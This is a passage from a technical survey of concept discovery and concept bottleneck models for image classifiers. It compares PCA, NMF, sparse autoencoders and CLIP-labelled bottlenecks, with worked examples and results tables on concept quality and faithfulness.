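- PCA subtracts the average patch and looks for the direction in which the patches vary most, which is (1, −1). On this scale the mouth scores 2, the eyes score −2 and the patch with both scores 0. With a second direction, (1, 1), PCA rebuilds all three patches exactly, but neither direction corresponds to a part of the face.
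- NMF finds (1, 0) for the mouth and (0, 1) for the eyes, and rebuilds the last patch as 4 times each. It can only add directions and never subtract them, so it tends to find parts.

If a sparse autoencoder may use two directions per patch, it finds the same two as NMF. If it may use only one per patch but can have three in total, it can reconstruct every patch with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The last direction is a separate concept, "mouth with eyes". The sparsity limit therefore affects which concepts the method finds, even though the network and the patches are the same.

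Fel and colleagues point out another weakness of PCA in their 2023 comparison. If every image of a dog shows its head, the head contributes little to the variation among the images, so PCA may miss it. PCA can also reconstruct negative activations at layers that never produce them. K-means centres stay realistic because they are averages of real activations.

### Concepts with more than one direction

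Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue that a single direction may be too narrow to represent a concept. MCD represents a concept as a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or something with more dimensions. It first expresses each patch's activations as a combination of the activations of as few other patches as possible. The patches in each combination tend to come from the same subspace, so the method can group them. PCA then finds the main directions within each group.

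Take a layer with three neurons. Suppose the concept "fur" is the plane of all activations whose last number is 0, and "whiskers" is the line through (1, 0, 1). A patch with activations (3, 2, 1) splits into

(3, 2, 1) = (2, 2, 0) + (1, 0, 1)

This is the only possible split, because only the whiskers concept contributes to the last number. The length of each part measures how strongly the concept is present, so fur scores √8 ≈ 2.8 and whiskers √2 ≈ 1.4. MCD puts any direction that no concept covers into a leftover subspace, so it rebuilds every activation exactly, but the leftover part has no interpretation.

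A patch can be split into concepts in only one way if each concept is independent of all the others taken together. Vielhaben and colleagues assume the weaker condition that no two concepts share a direction, and report that this always held in their experiments. With more than two concepts, that condition is not enough. For example, the lines through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) share no direction, but a patch at (1, 1) could be one unit of the diagonal concept or one unit of each of the others.

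### How the methods compare

Fel and colleagues ran PCA, k-means and NMF on the next-to-last layer of three networks, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. Their results for ResNet-50 were:

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding error, relative to the activations | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of scores equal to zero | 0% | 95% | 44% |
| Change in the directions between subsets of the images | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

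The methods ranked in the same order on the other two networks. PCA reconstructed the activations best, as is mathematically guaranteed for a given number of directions, but its directions changed most when Fel and colleagues fitted it to different subsets of 1,000 images. NMF's reconstruction error was close to PCA's, and its stability was closer to that of k-means.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could understand the concepts. They divided 157 online workers among the three methods and three combinations of network and dataset. Each worker saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts, each illustrated by examples, it belonged to. Guessing would give 20%:

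| Network and data | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, CUB birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception V3. The workers' ratings did not reflect the difference. On ImageNet, workers who saw PCA concepts were about as confident as the others but were right much less often.

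Grobrügge and colleagues gave 41 people a similar task with ten ImageNet classes. Participants matched the highlighted region correctly 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD. They marked 67% of HU-MCD's concepts as recognisable, 46% of ACE's and 50% of MCD's. MCD scored lower than ACE at matching, even though participants recognised more of its concepts, because many of its concepts for the same class looked alike. When the researchers counted only concepts that a participant had described uniquely, the share was 61% for HU-MCD and 38% for MCD.

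These results are good evidence that how a method cuts up images matters to people. MCD and HU-MCD use the same kind of subspace, but HU-MCD's segments follow the outlines of objects. The study does not separate the effect of SAM from that of the new masking, or include ICE or CRAFT. ACE's low score can't be compared directly with the 45–79% for k-means in the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues clustered activations from whole photographs instead of grey-filled segments, and they drew the options from the five most important concepts, whereas Grobrügge and colleagues drew them from the top ten.

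### Sparse autoencoders for vision models

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually build a separate dictionary for each class. A sparse autoencoder can learn one large dictionary for a whole network. Its encoder is typically a single layer,

u = σ(aW + b)

where a is the list of activations, W and b are learned weights and constants, and σ sets most of the results to zero. In the version called TopK, σ keeps only the K largest. The decoder is the weighted sum of directions. Training can process the data in small batches, like the training of any neural network, so the method scales to far more patches than standard k-means or NMF. The dictionary can also have more directions than the layer has neurons. This is useful if the network stores many concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

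Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of four large vision models, making 50 passes over up to 250 million image patches. For the same number of non-zero scores, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately than two variants of NMF that allow negative activations.

A large dictionary is hard to use as an explanation. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) note in *ANYBOTTLE* that dictionaries with thousands of directions often contain duplicates and split one property among several directions, so their method selects a few concepts for a particular task. It starts with an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, and an autoencoder's dictionary. In each round, it finds the images on which a simple model using the selected concepts differs most from the teacher. Within those images, it finds the regions that matter to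 the teacher but not to the simple model, and adds the concept from those regions that best accounts for the remaining difference.

The selected concepts form a concept bottleneck without any concept labels. Across six image and two text datasets, these bottlenecks stayed close to the teacher's accuracy while using at most about a tenth as many concepts as other label-free bottlenecks. Stammer and colleagues name the concepts last, when only a few dozen remain, and say that a person should still check the names. The selection method depends on the dictionary already containing suitable directions. If the autoencoder has mixed two properties in one direction, choosing fewer directions will not separate them.

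### Two dictionaries that fit equally well

Suppose one neuron responds to stripes and another to grass, and two patches have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). The dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) rebuilds both exactly:

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(1, 2) = 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1)

The dictionary (2, 1), (1, 2) also rebuilds both exactly, with each scoring 1 on one direction and 0 on the other. Both solutions use only numbers that are zero or more, so NMF does not favor either dictionary. The concepts in this one are "stripes with some grass" and "grass with some stripes", while those in the other are "stripes" and "grass".

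The choice of dictionary can change the explanation. Suppose the head computes the zebra score as 3 × stripes − 1 × grass. The patches score 5 and 1. With the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), grass has a weight of −1, so an analyst would conclude that grass lowers the zebra score. With (2, 1), (1, 2), the weights are 5 and 1, and neither concept lowers it. Both explanations give the correct score for both patches.

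There are infinitely many other solutions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes what a dictionary can rebuild with non-negative scores as a cone, the set of all sums

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ with every c ≥ 0

In two dimensions, the cone is the wedge between the two directions. Any pair of non-negative directions works if its wedge contains both patches. According to the paper, concept bottleneck models with non-negative concept values have the same geometry, but their cone comes from labelled concepts, while in concept discovery it is computed from the activations alone.

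Preferring sparsity would break the tie in favour of the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), because each patch then needs only one of them. But if the network treats stripes and grass separately, this sparser answer is less accurate.

### What makes a dictionary unique

An identifiability result is a proof that the data determine the dictionary, apart from the order and length of its directions. Such proofs need assumptions about how the concepts occur. The patches (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4) from the dog's face give an example for NMF. Scores and directions in NMF cannot be negative, so nothing can cancel, and any direction used to rebuild (4, 0) must have a zero in second place. The dictionary must therefore contain a multiple of (1, 0). By the same argument, (0, 4) requires a multiple of (0, 1). With only two directions available, no other dictionary rebuilds the patches exactly.

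This argument relied on each concept appearing alone in some patch and having a neuron that responded to it but not to the other concept. If either condition fails, there may be several solutions. For example, if the patches (2, 1) and (1, 2) are the true concepts, each concept appears alone in a patch, but both neurons respond to both concepts.

Proofs that a sparse dictionary can recover the underlying concepts typically assume that each patch contains only a few concepts, that the concepts occur in many different combinations, and that combining a few directions never gives the same result as combining a different few. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) violate the last condition when a patch may use two of them, because the first two add up to the third.

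Photographs often fail to meet such conditions. If every striped patch in the data also shows short hair, adding more photographs of zebras would not provide examples of stripes alone, but adding photographs of striped shirts might. It is also impossible to check whether a trained network's concepts are sparse without already knowing what they are. Fel and colleagues therefore tested their autoencoders on artificial mixtures of images, where they knew which components the dictionary should separate.

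### How much dictionaries change between runs

Even when a best dictionary exists, no known algorithm for NMF finds it efficiently. CRAFT alternates between adjusting the scores with the directions fixed and the directions with the scores fixed. It stops when neither step can improve the solution, which may not be the best one and can depend on the starting point.

Fel and colleagues measured the effect for sparse autoencoders by training each one four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries of n directions, they paired up the directions in the way that gave the highest average cosine similarity:

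stability = max over pairings of (1/n) Σⱼ cos(dⱼ, d′ₚ₍ⱼ₎)

Here dⱼ is a direction from one run and d′ₚ₍ⱼ₎ is its partner from the other. A value of 1 means the runs found the same directions. For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, a widely used vision model, the value was about 0.5. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, and the similarity to its match was only 0.58.

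As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of 0.5 as half the concepts surviving and half being new. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction had shifted by 60 degrees and none had survived intact. A high value can hide differences too. The two stripes-and-grass dictionaries have a stability of 0.89 but lead to opposite conclusions about whether any concept lowers the zebra score.

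Their remedy is the archetypal autoencoder, which requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA, where every number in W is zero or more and each row adds up to 1

One method requires each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of patch activations. For the patches (2, 1) and (1, 2), this rules out the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), because neither direction lies on the line segment between the patches. The only pair on that segment that rebuilds both patches exactly is (2, 1), (1, 2). The constraint made the dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from the averages, also matched the accuracy of standard sparse autoencoders.

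The archetypal constraint makes results repeatable, but it does so by choosing, among equally good solutions, one that stays close to the data. If stripes and grass never occur apart, it will find mixtures of the two every time. The separate concepts would lie outside the averages of the data that the constraint allows, even if the head treats stripes and grass differently.

### What a discovered concept lacks

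Unlike an attribute such as "has hooves", which has a name before anyone records its values, a discovered concept begins as a direction and a set of scores, and people must name it from the images that score highest. Those images reveal little about patches with middling scores. If a direction's top ten patches all show car wheels, people might name it "wheel" and miss that it also gives moderate scores to clock faces and dinner plates. The scores also need not lie between 0 and 1. ICE produces a score for every position in the image, so Kůr and colleagues add a separate function that turns this map of scores into a single value before they treat it as a concept.

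Discovered concepts are also not guaranteed to match human concepts one to one. For one class, ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny water, all of which people would call "ocean". Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treated these surfaces differently or the clustering had split one concept into three.

The opposite error is that several concepts can merge in the late layers of a network. CRAFT tries to separate them by taking the 10% of crops with the highest score for a concept and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people five crops, one of them from a different concept of the same class. The 37 participants without a background in computer vision found the odd one 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the sub-concepts. For 36 machine-learning experts, the rise from 70%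 to 75% was not statistically significant.

The analyst also chooses the number of concepts, and that choice can change all of them. Zhang and colleagues note that increasing the number by one adds a new direction in PCA but produces a new set in NMF. Going from ten concepts to eleven with NMF can therefore change any of the original ten, including those that somebody has already named. In a table of animal attributes, adding a column does not change existing attributes such as "has hooves".

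## Labelling and naming concepts with image–text models

Concept bottlenecks need a label for every concept in every training image, and discovered concepts need names. Researchers now often use image–text models for both jobs. These models score how well a phrase fits an image. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

### How CLIP scores a phrase

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on a large collection of captioned images, so that an image's list is more similar to the list for its own caption than to the lists for other captions. If I is the list for an image and T the list for a phrase, the score is their cosine similarity:

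score = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

Suppose each list has only two numbers and a zebra photograph gets (0.6, 0.8). If "stripes" gets (0.8, 0.6) and "lives in water" gets (0.8, −0.6), their scores with the photograph are 0.96 and 0.

CLIP seems to remove the need for hand-made attribute tables. It can fill in all 1.3 million cells of the CUB table, and adding a column only takes typing a phrase. It can also classify photographs if the phrases are class names. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large version of CLIP picks the right one of 1,000 ImageNet classes for 75.3% of photographs, and the right species for 62.3% of bird photographs, without further training on either dataset.

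However, a CLIP score isn't yet a concept value, because it can be negative and it measures how well the phrase fits the whole image. A photograph of a zebra in tall grass might fit "hooves" quite well even if the grass hides them, because zebras and hooves appear together in captions.

### Projecting activations onto concept directions

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn a trained network into a concept bottleneck without changing its backbone, the part that computes activations from the image. The recipe has four steps:

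1. Choose the concepts. One source is ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words. For each class, Yuksekgonul and colleagues collected the terms linked to it by five relations, such as "has a" and "made of". For "cat", this gives terms such as "whiskers" and "sharp claws".
2. Find a vector for each concept. This can be a CAV, which they trained on 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. If the backbone is CLIP's image network, the text network's list for the phrase can serve as the vector, and the concept needs no example images.
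3. Compute a score for each concept by projecting the activations a onto its vector c:

   score = (a · c) / ‖c‖²

4. Train a head that predicts the class from a weighted sum of the scores, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.

If the activations are (3, 1) and the concept vector is (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5, because the part of the activations that lies along the vector is 1.5 times as long as the vector. The method computes each score separately, so the scores of two concepts with similar vectors rise and fall together.

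Concept labels from one dataset can be used for another. For a skin-lesion task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight concepts labelled in a different dermatology dataset. The resulting model had a 0.947 probability of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, compared with 0.963 for the original network. The researchers did not use CLIP phrases for this task, and they warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue whitish veils".

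CLIP works better on everyday photographs, but a bottleneck still loses accuracy, and how much depends on the choice of concepts. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the original model was 70.1% accurate. A bottleneck with 170 concepts from labelled images reached 52.0%, and one with 527 ConceptNet phrases reached 60.0%.

To recover the rest, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual, a second predictor r that works directly on the activations:

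prediction = g(concept scores) + r(activations)

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the head g first and keep it fixed while they train r, so that r only has to supply what the concepts miss. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 69.1%. The residual r is a side channel that bypasses the concepts, so correcting a concept changes only the output of g. They found that r mostly changed the prediction when the concept part was wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

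*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tries to name the information missing from a model's concept set. It trains a new vector to fill the gap, replaces that vector with the closest match from a large bank of candidate phrases, and repeats the process.

### Concept lists written by a language model

ConceptNet covers only the words and relations that people have entered. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced it with a language model in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), and used CLIP to label the concepts:

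1. Ask GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to list features of each class, and merge the answers into one list.
2. Filter the list. Remove phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or too close to another phrase (a cosine similarity above 0.9). Also remove phrases that score low in CLIP on the training images, since these probably do not show them.
3. Fit a linear projection from the backbone's activations to one number per concept, so that the numbers follow CLIP's scores across the training images. Drop any concept for which the match is poor.
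4. Train a sparse head on these numbers, with a target of 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

Removing phrases close to class names prevents explanations such as "zebra, because zebra". In step 3, the backbone can be any image network, because CLIP only provides the training targets. The measure of agreement comes from CLIP-Dissect, a method that names a neuron by finding the phrase whose CLIP scores best match its activations over a set of images. If qᵢ is the projection's output for image i and pᵢ is CLIP's score, the agreement is the cosine similarity of their cubes:

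agreement = Σᵢ qᵢ³ pᵢ³ / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Cubing gives most weight to the images in which the concept is strongest. Suppose CLIP's scores for three images are (2, 1, 0). An output of (2, 0, 0) misses the weaker example, and an output of (1, 1, 0) treats the two examples as equal. Ordinary cosine similarity is higher for the second output (0.95 against 0.89). After cubing both the scores and the outputs, it is higher for the first (0.99 against 0.79).

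LaBo, which Yang and colleagues published in 2023, also starts from GPT-3 descriptions but uses CLIP's scores directly as concept values, which ties it to a CLIP backbone. It shortens the list of descriptions with submodular optimisation, which suits measures where an item adds less, or at most the same, as the set grows. For example, suppose the value of a list is the number of classes it helps to recognise. "Striped coat" helps with zebras and tigers, so it adds 2. "Black-and-white stripes" helps only with zebras, so it adds 1 to an empty list but nothing to a list that already has "striped coat". "Fins" helps with dolphins and adds 1 in either case, so the best list of two is "striped coat" and "fins".

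*Concepts from Representations* (2026) suggests how a related method could work without CLIP. A language model uses the captions of some images to label which ones contain a concept, and those images then define a CAV. The method was more accurate than LaBo across 11 datasets (p = 0.005).

### Labels tied to regions of the image

Filtering doesn't remove every unsuitable phrase. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found "loud music" and "location" among the concepts of a label-free bottleneck, although neither is a visible property. They also found that predicted concepts often did not match the image. Their method, *VLG-CBM*, accepts a concept only if an object detector can locate it in the image.

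VLG-CBM also gets a list of each class's visible features from a language model. For every training image, it passes the features of that image's class to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase and gives each box a confidence. If the list for crows is "black wings", "thick beak" and "black feet", and the boxes in one photograph have confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, then a threshold of 0.3 gives the photograph the labels 1, 1 and 0. Phrases that don't pass the threshold in any image are dropped from the list, which removes most features that aren't visible.

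The concept layer then learns from these yes-or-no labels, as in an ordinary bottleneck. Srivastava and colleagues also crop some training images to a single box and label only the concept in that box. This teaches the model to recognise a beak from the beak itself rather than from the rest of the bird.

One weakness of this procedure is that the detector looks only for phrases on the list for the image's own class, and every other concept gets a 0. If "black wings" is on the list for crows but not on the list for another black bird, every photograph of the other bird is labelled as lacking black wings. The labels then depend on the species as well as on what the photograph shows.

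### Counting the concepts behind a prediction

A long concept list makes an accuracy figure hard to interpret, because a head with enough concepts can score well even if the concepts are random. A long list also makes explanations hard to read. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the head:

NEC = (1/C) × (number of non-zero weights)

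C is the number of classes. Suppose a head with three classes and four concepts has these weights:

| Class | Stripes | Hooves | Fins | Fur | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tiger | 1.8 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Dolphin | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |

There are six non-zero weights, so NEC = 6/3 = 2. If every class used every concept, the NEC would be 4.

Keeping a large head and showing users only the five concepts that contributed most can leave out much of what decided a prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by deleting all but the five largest weights for each bird species and checking how many predictions changed. For the label-free bottleneck, 49% changed, and for LaBo 81%, compared with only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained to an NEC of 5.

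To compare methods fairly, they adjust the penalty on the head's weights until the NEC is 5 and then measure accuracy. Shi and colleagues add their own multimodal bottleneck to the comparison. All these models use the same small CLIP backbone:

| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 41.97% | 24.27% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 84.05% | 56.52% | 31.35% | 52.88% |
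| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 60.38% | 59.74% |
| Multimodal bottleneck | 88.69% | 66.34% | 58.79% | 70.49% |

The accuracy gaps depend on the number of concepts allowed. On the bird dataset, VLG-CBM leads LaBo by 18 points at an NEC of 5, but by only 7 points when accuracy is averaged over six settings from 5 to 30. LaBo was not designed for a head as sparse as an NEC of 5, so the comparison at that setting measures its performance only under that limit.

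At an NEC of 5, a person may still have to check more than five concepts, because a sparse head for ImageNet can use a different five for each of the 1,000 classes. LM4CV, another method in the comparison, gives every class a weight for every concept, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five concepts in total. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 3.77%.

For the multimodal bottleneck, Shi and colleagues train one concept layer for images and another for text, so a class name also gets a value for each concept. The class score is the sum of the five largest products of the image's values and the class name's values, after setting negative values to zero and scaling. Because the model has no trained head, a user can add a class by typing its name.

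With a larger CLIP backbone, this model was 81.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 83.9% for a linear classifier on CLIP's activations. On the birds, the two scored 75.0% and 84.5%. Shi and colleagues also trained a version on general captioned images, with a fixed list of 15,000 concepts and no limit of five, and tested it on datasets it had not seen. It scored 66.1% on ImageNet and 36.3% on the birds, compared with 75.3% and 62.3% for CLIP alone. They suggest that the general list may lack the attributes that distinguish birds.

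### Discovering directions first and naming them afterwards

A language model can list concepts that the network doesn't represent. Discover-then-Name, which Rao and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by reversing the order. The version that Stammer and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for a large general collection of images. It turns 512 activations into scores for 4,096 directions.
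2. Name each direction with the phrase from a vocabulary that matches it best according to CLIP.
3. For each new task, train a linear head on the 4,096 scores, with a penalty that favours small and zero weights.

The first two steps don't depend on the task, so the same named dictionary can be used for many tasks. But every direction gets the name that matches it best, even if the match is poor, so the name can be as misleading as one that people choose from the top-scoring images.

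AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues, names only the directions it has selected for a task. The table shows how many of its 8,192 directions it kept and how close it came to its teacher, the ordinary classifier that guides the selection:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts kept | Accuracy minus teacher's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (everyday objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
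| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

Accuracy here is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over classes. The number of concepts needed depends more on the difficulty of the images than on the number of classes. Classifying seven kinds of skin lesion took more concepts than classifying 102 kinds of flower. The skin-lesion result also required training the autoencoder further on that dataset. With the general dictionary, the bottleneck's accuracy was 12.4 points below the teacher's, presumably because the autoencoder had learned little about skin from everyday photographs.

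The method also works on text. On news articles with four topics, about 94 concepts gave 90.36% accuracy, compared with 90.42% for a linear classifier on 31,477 directions. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 concepts gave 76.03%, compared with 73.58% for 25,893 directions.

AnyBottle can also vary the number of concepts from one image to the next. During the last stage of training, it keeps only the first l concepts it selected and sets the rest to zero, with l chosen at random each time. The head learns to work with any number of concepts, so a user can stop adding them once the prediction is confident enough. The prediction took two concepts to reach 90% confidence for a photograph of a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% for a photograph of a polar bear.

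To name the selected concepts, Stammer and colleagues use MAIA, an automated agent that runs experiments on a concept, for example by editing an image to see whether its score depends on colour or shape. This is impractical for thousands of directions but feasible for a few dozen. MAIA still makes mistakes, such as naming one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" although several of the images that activated it more plausibly showed a chainsaw handle. The concepts also inherit the teacher's faults, because AnyBottle selects them to match the teacher. If the teacher recognises a lesion by a ruler in the picture, the bottleneck may do the same.

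### Correcting the labels with a few human ones

CLIP and object detectors make mistakes when they label images. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) introduces VH-CBM, which adds a small number of human labels. The model relies on the idea that an image–text model places similar images close together even though it may give a single image the wrong score.

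VH-CBM first turns every image into a list of numbers z with a frozen model such as CLIP. People then label the concepts in a few images, and a Gaussian process spreads these labels to the others. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values at nearby points, and also says how uncertain the estimate is. Debole and colleagues measure the closeness of two images by

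K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

where α and ρ are constants learned from the data. With α = 1, two images at a distance of ρ have a closeness of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3ρ have a closeness of 0.01. A labelled zebra therefore influences the "stripes" estimate for similar pictures and hardly affects the estimate for a distant one. Finally, a linear head learns to predict the class from the estimated concepts on all the training images, which need only class labels.

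In the experiments, people began with 40 labelled images and added labels in five rounds of 60, for a total of 340. In each round, VH-CBM asked for the concepts it was least certain about. The test used the datasets' own concept lists, so it measured the quality of the labels and not of the lists. Debole and colleagues report a macro F1 score, which for a concept is the average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent". The table gives the results for 112 bird attributes and 39 attributes of celebrity faces:

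| Model | Images with human concept labels | Bird concepts | Bird species | Face concepts | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | none | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Label-free bottleneck | none | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VLG-CBM | none | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 340 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 340 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | all | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

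For a concept that 20% of the images show, always answering "absent" gives a macro F1 of 0.44. The label-free bottleneck scored only slightly higher on the bird concepts, at 0.48, yet it predicted the species more accurately than VLG-CBM, whose concepts scored far higher. On the faces, it predicted gender almost perfectly with concepts that scored only 0.58. Accurate class predictions are therefore poor evidence that the concepts are right.

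The 340 images, 7% of the bird training set and 1.4% of the faces, brought the concepts much closer to those of a fully labelled model. The cause of the higher species score is less certain. Some of the gain probably comes from the activations VH-CBM starts from, which the ordinary bottleneck does not use and which come from a model trained on a huge image collection. When DINO, a vision model trained without captions, replaced CLIP, VH-CBM scored 0.89 for the bird concepts and 0.88 for the species.

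Skin lesions were a harder test because neither CLIP nor DINO separates them well. All three methods without human labels scored 0.42 for the concepts, while VH-CBM scored 0.67 with CLIP and 0.66 with DINO. With DINO, a linear probe trained on a small share of human labels did about as well as VH-CBM on the skin lesions and the faces. The improvement on those datasets therefore came mainly from the human labels, not the Gaussian process.

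## Whether a concept means what its name says

Concept quality is how well a concept's score tracks the property it is named after, on the data being explained. A "stripes" score has high quality on a set of photographs if it is high for striped things and low for everything else. Task accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly, does not measure this. Swapping the names "stripes" and "hooves" in a trained bottleneck leaves accuracy unchanged, because the head still receives the same numbers, but it makes explanations that use either name wrong.

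Schmalwasser and colleagues study this property in post-hoc bottlenecks, where a concept projection π turns a frozen network's activations into concept scores. They call a projection "faithful" if it makes

average of L(π(a(x)), c)

as small as possible over the images of the task. Here a(x) stands for the activations of image x, c for its true concept values, and L for a loss that grows as the scores move away from those values. Other researchers mostly use "faithfulness" for agreement between an explanation and the model's computation, so "concept quality" is the clearer name. The two also differ slightly. The best available projection meets the formal definition even if the activations contain too little information to detect the concept, but its concept quality would be low.

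### Accurate predictions from random concepts

Meaningless concepts can support an accurate classifier. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the original head computes the zebra score as 3a₁ − a₂. Instead of real concepts, the bottleneck uses the random directions (1, 2) and (2, −1), which give the scores

s₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and s₂ = 2a₁ − a₂

A new head can then compute (s₁ + 7s₂) / 5, which equals 3a₁ − a₂ for every image. With the activations (3, 1), both scores are 5 and both heads give 8. The new head in effect rebuilds the activations and applies the old head to them.

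Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that this works exactly under three assumptions:

- The activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, which may be far fewer than the number of neurons.
- The original head is a weighted sum, followed only by the step that turns class scores into probabilities.
- The bottleneck has at least m directions, drawn at random from a normal distribution, and any function it then applies to the scores is reversible.

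Real activations more plausibly lie near a curved surface. In that case, the number of random directions needed to preserve the distances between activations grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A flexible enough head could then approximate the original classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that activations may not always lie near such a surface.

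They fixed random directions in place of the concepts and trained only the head on CUB, Elements and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the number of directions grew, accuracy approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck, and the error in rebuilding the activations fell. Bottlenecks with concepts from Broden, ConceptNet or a language model were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random directions. Limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) should weaken this effect, because the head can then combine only a few random scores.

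### A test where the true concepts are known

The artificial Elements images allow a direct test, because their shapes, colours and textures are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a network on pictures with several objects, then built bottlenecks that sort pictures of a single object into 36 classes. They gave each bottleneck two heads. One learned from the concept scores in the usual way, while the other applied the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if the scores matched the concepts they were named after.

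| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures like those in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
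| Label-free bottleneck, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Label-free bottleneck, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained heads were almost perfect in every row, so none of the failures showed in their accuracy. The correct rule applied to VLG-CBM's concepts did little better than guessing, which gives about 3% with 36 classes.

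Concept accuracy can mislead too. VLG-CBM scored 85%, but Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, and, as with the bird attributes, "absent" is usually the right answer. Accuracy was misleadingly low when all the objects in a picture shared the concept. Only 70% of the yes-or-no answers were right, yet the correct rule worked almost perfectly. The CAVs pointed in nearly the same direction as the true ones (cosine similarity 0.97), so the fault was probably in the threshold between "yes" and "no".

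Schmalwasser and colleagues trace poor concepts to two causes. Either the images used to learn the concept differ from the images it is used to explain, or the labels contain consistent mistakes.

### When the concept images differ from the task's images

A "striped" direction learned from abstract patterns may not fit striped animals. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a result from research on moving models between datasets, which limits how large the error can be:

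error on the task ≤ error on the concept images + ½d + Ω + λ

The term d measures how different the two sets of activations are, Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the combined error of the best single rule for both sets. They argue that λ is negligible if a concept has the same definition in both sets. For datasets of equal size, the difference between concept sets then depends almost entirely on d.

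To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and measure the share ε that it gets wrong:

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

If the classifier does no better than guessing, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, d is 1.6, and the formula allows 0.8 of extra error, which rules out very little. The estimate is more useful for ranking concept sets. Its correlation with the loss of concept accuracy between datasets was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 for concepts that CUB shares with Broden.

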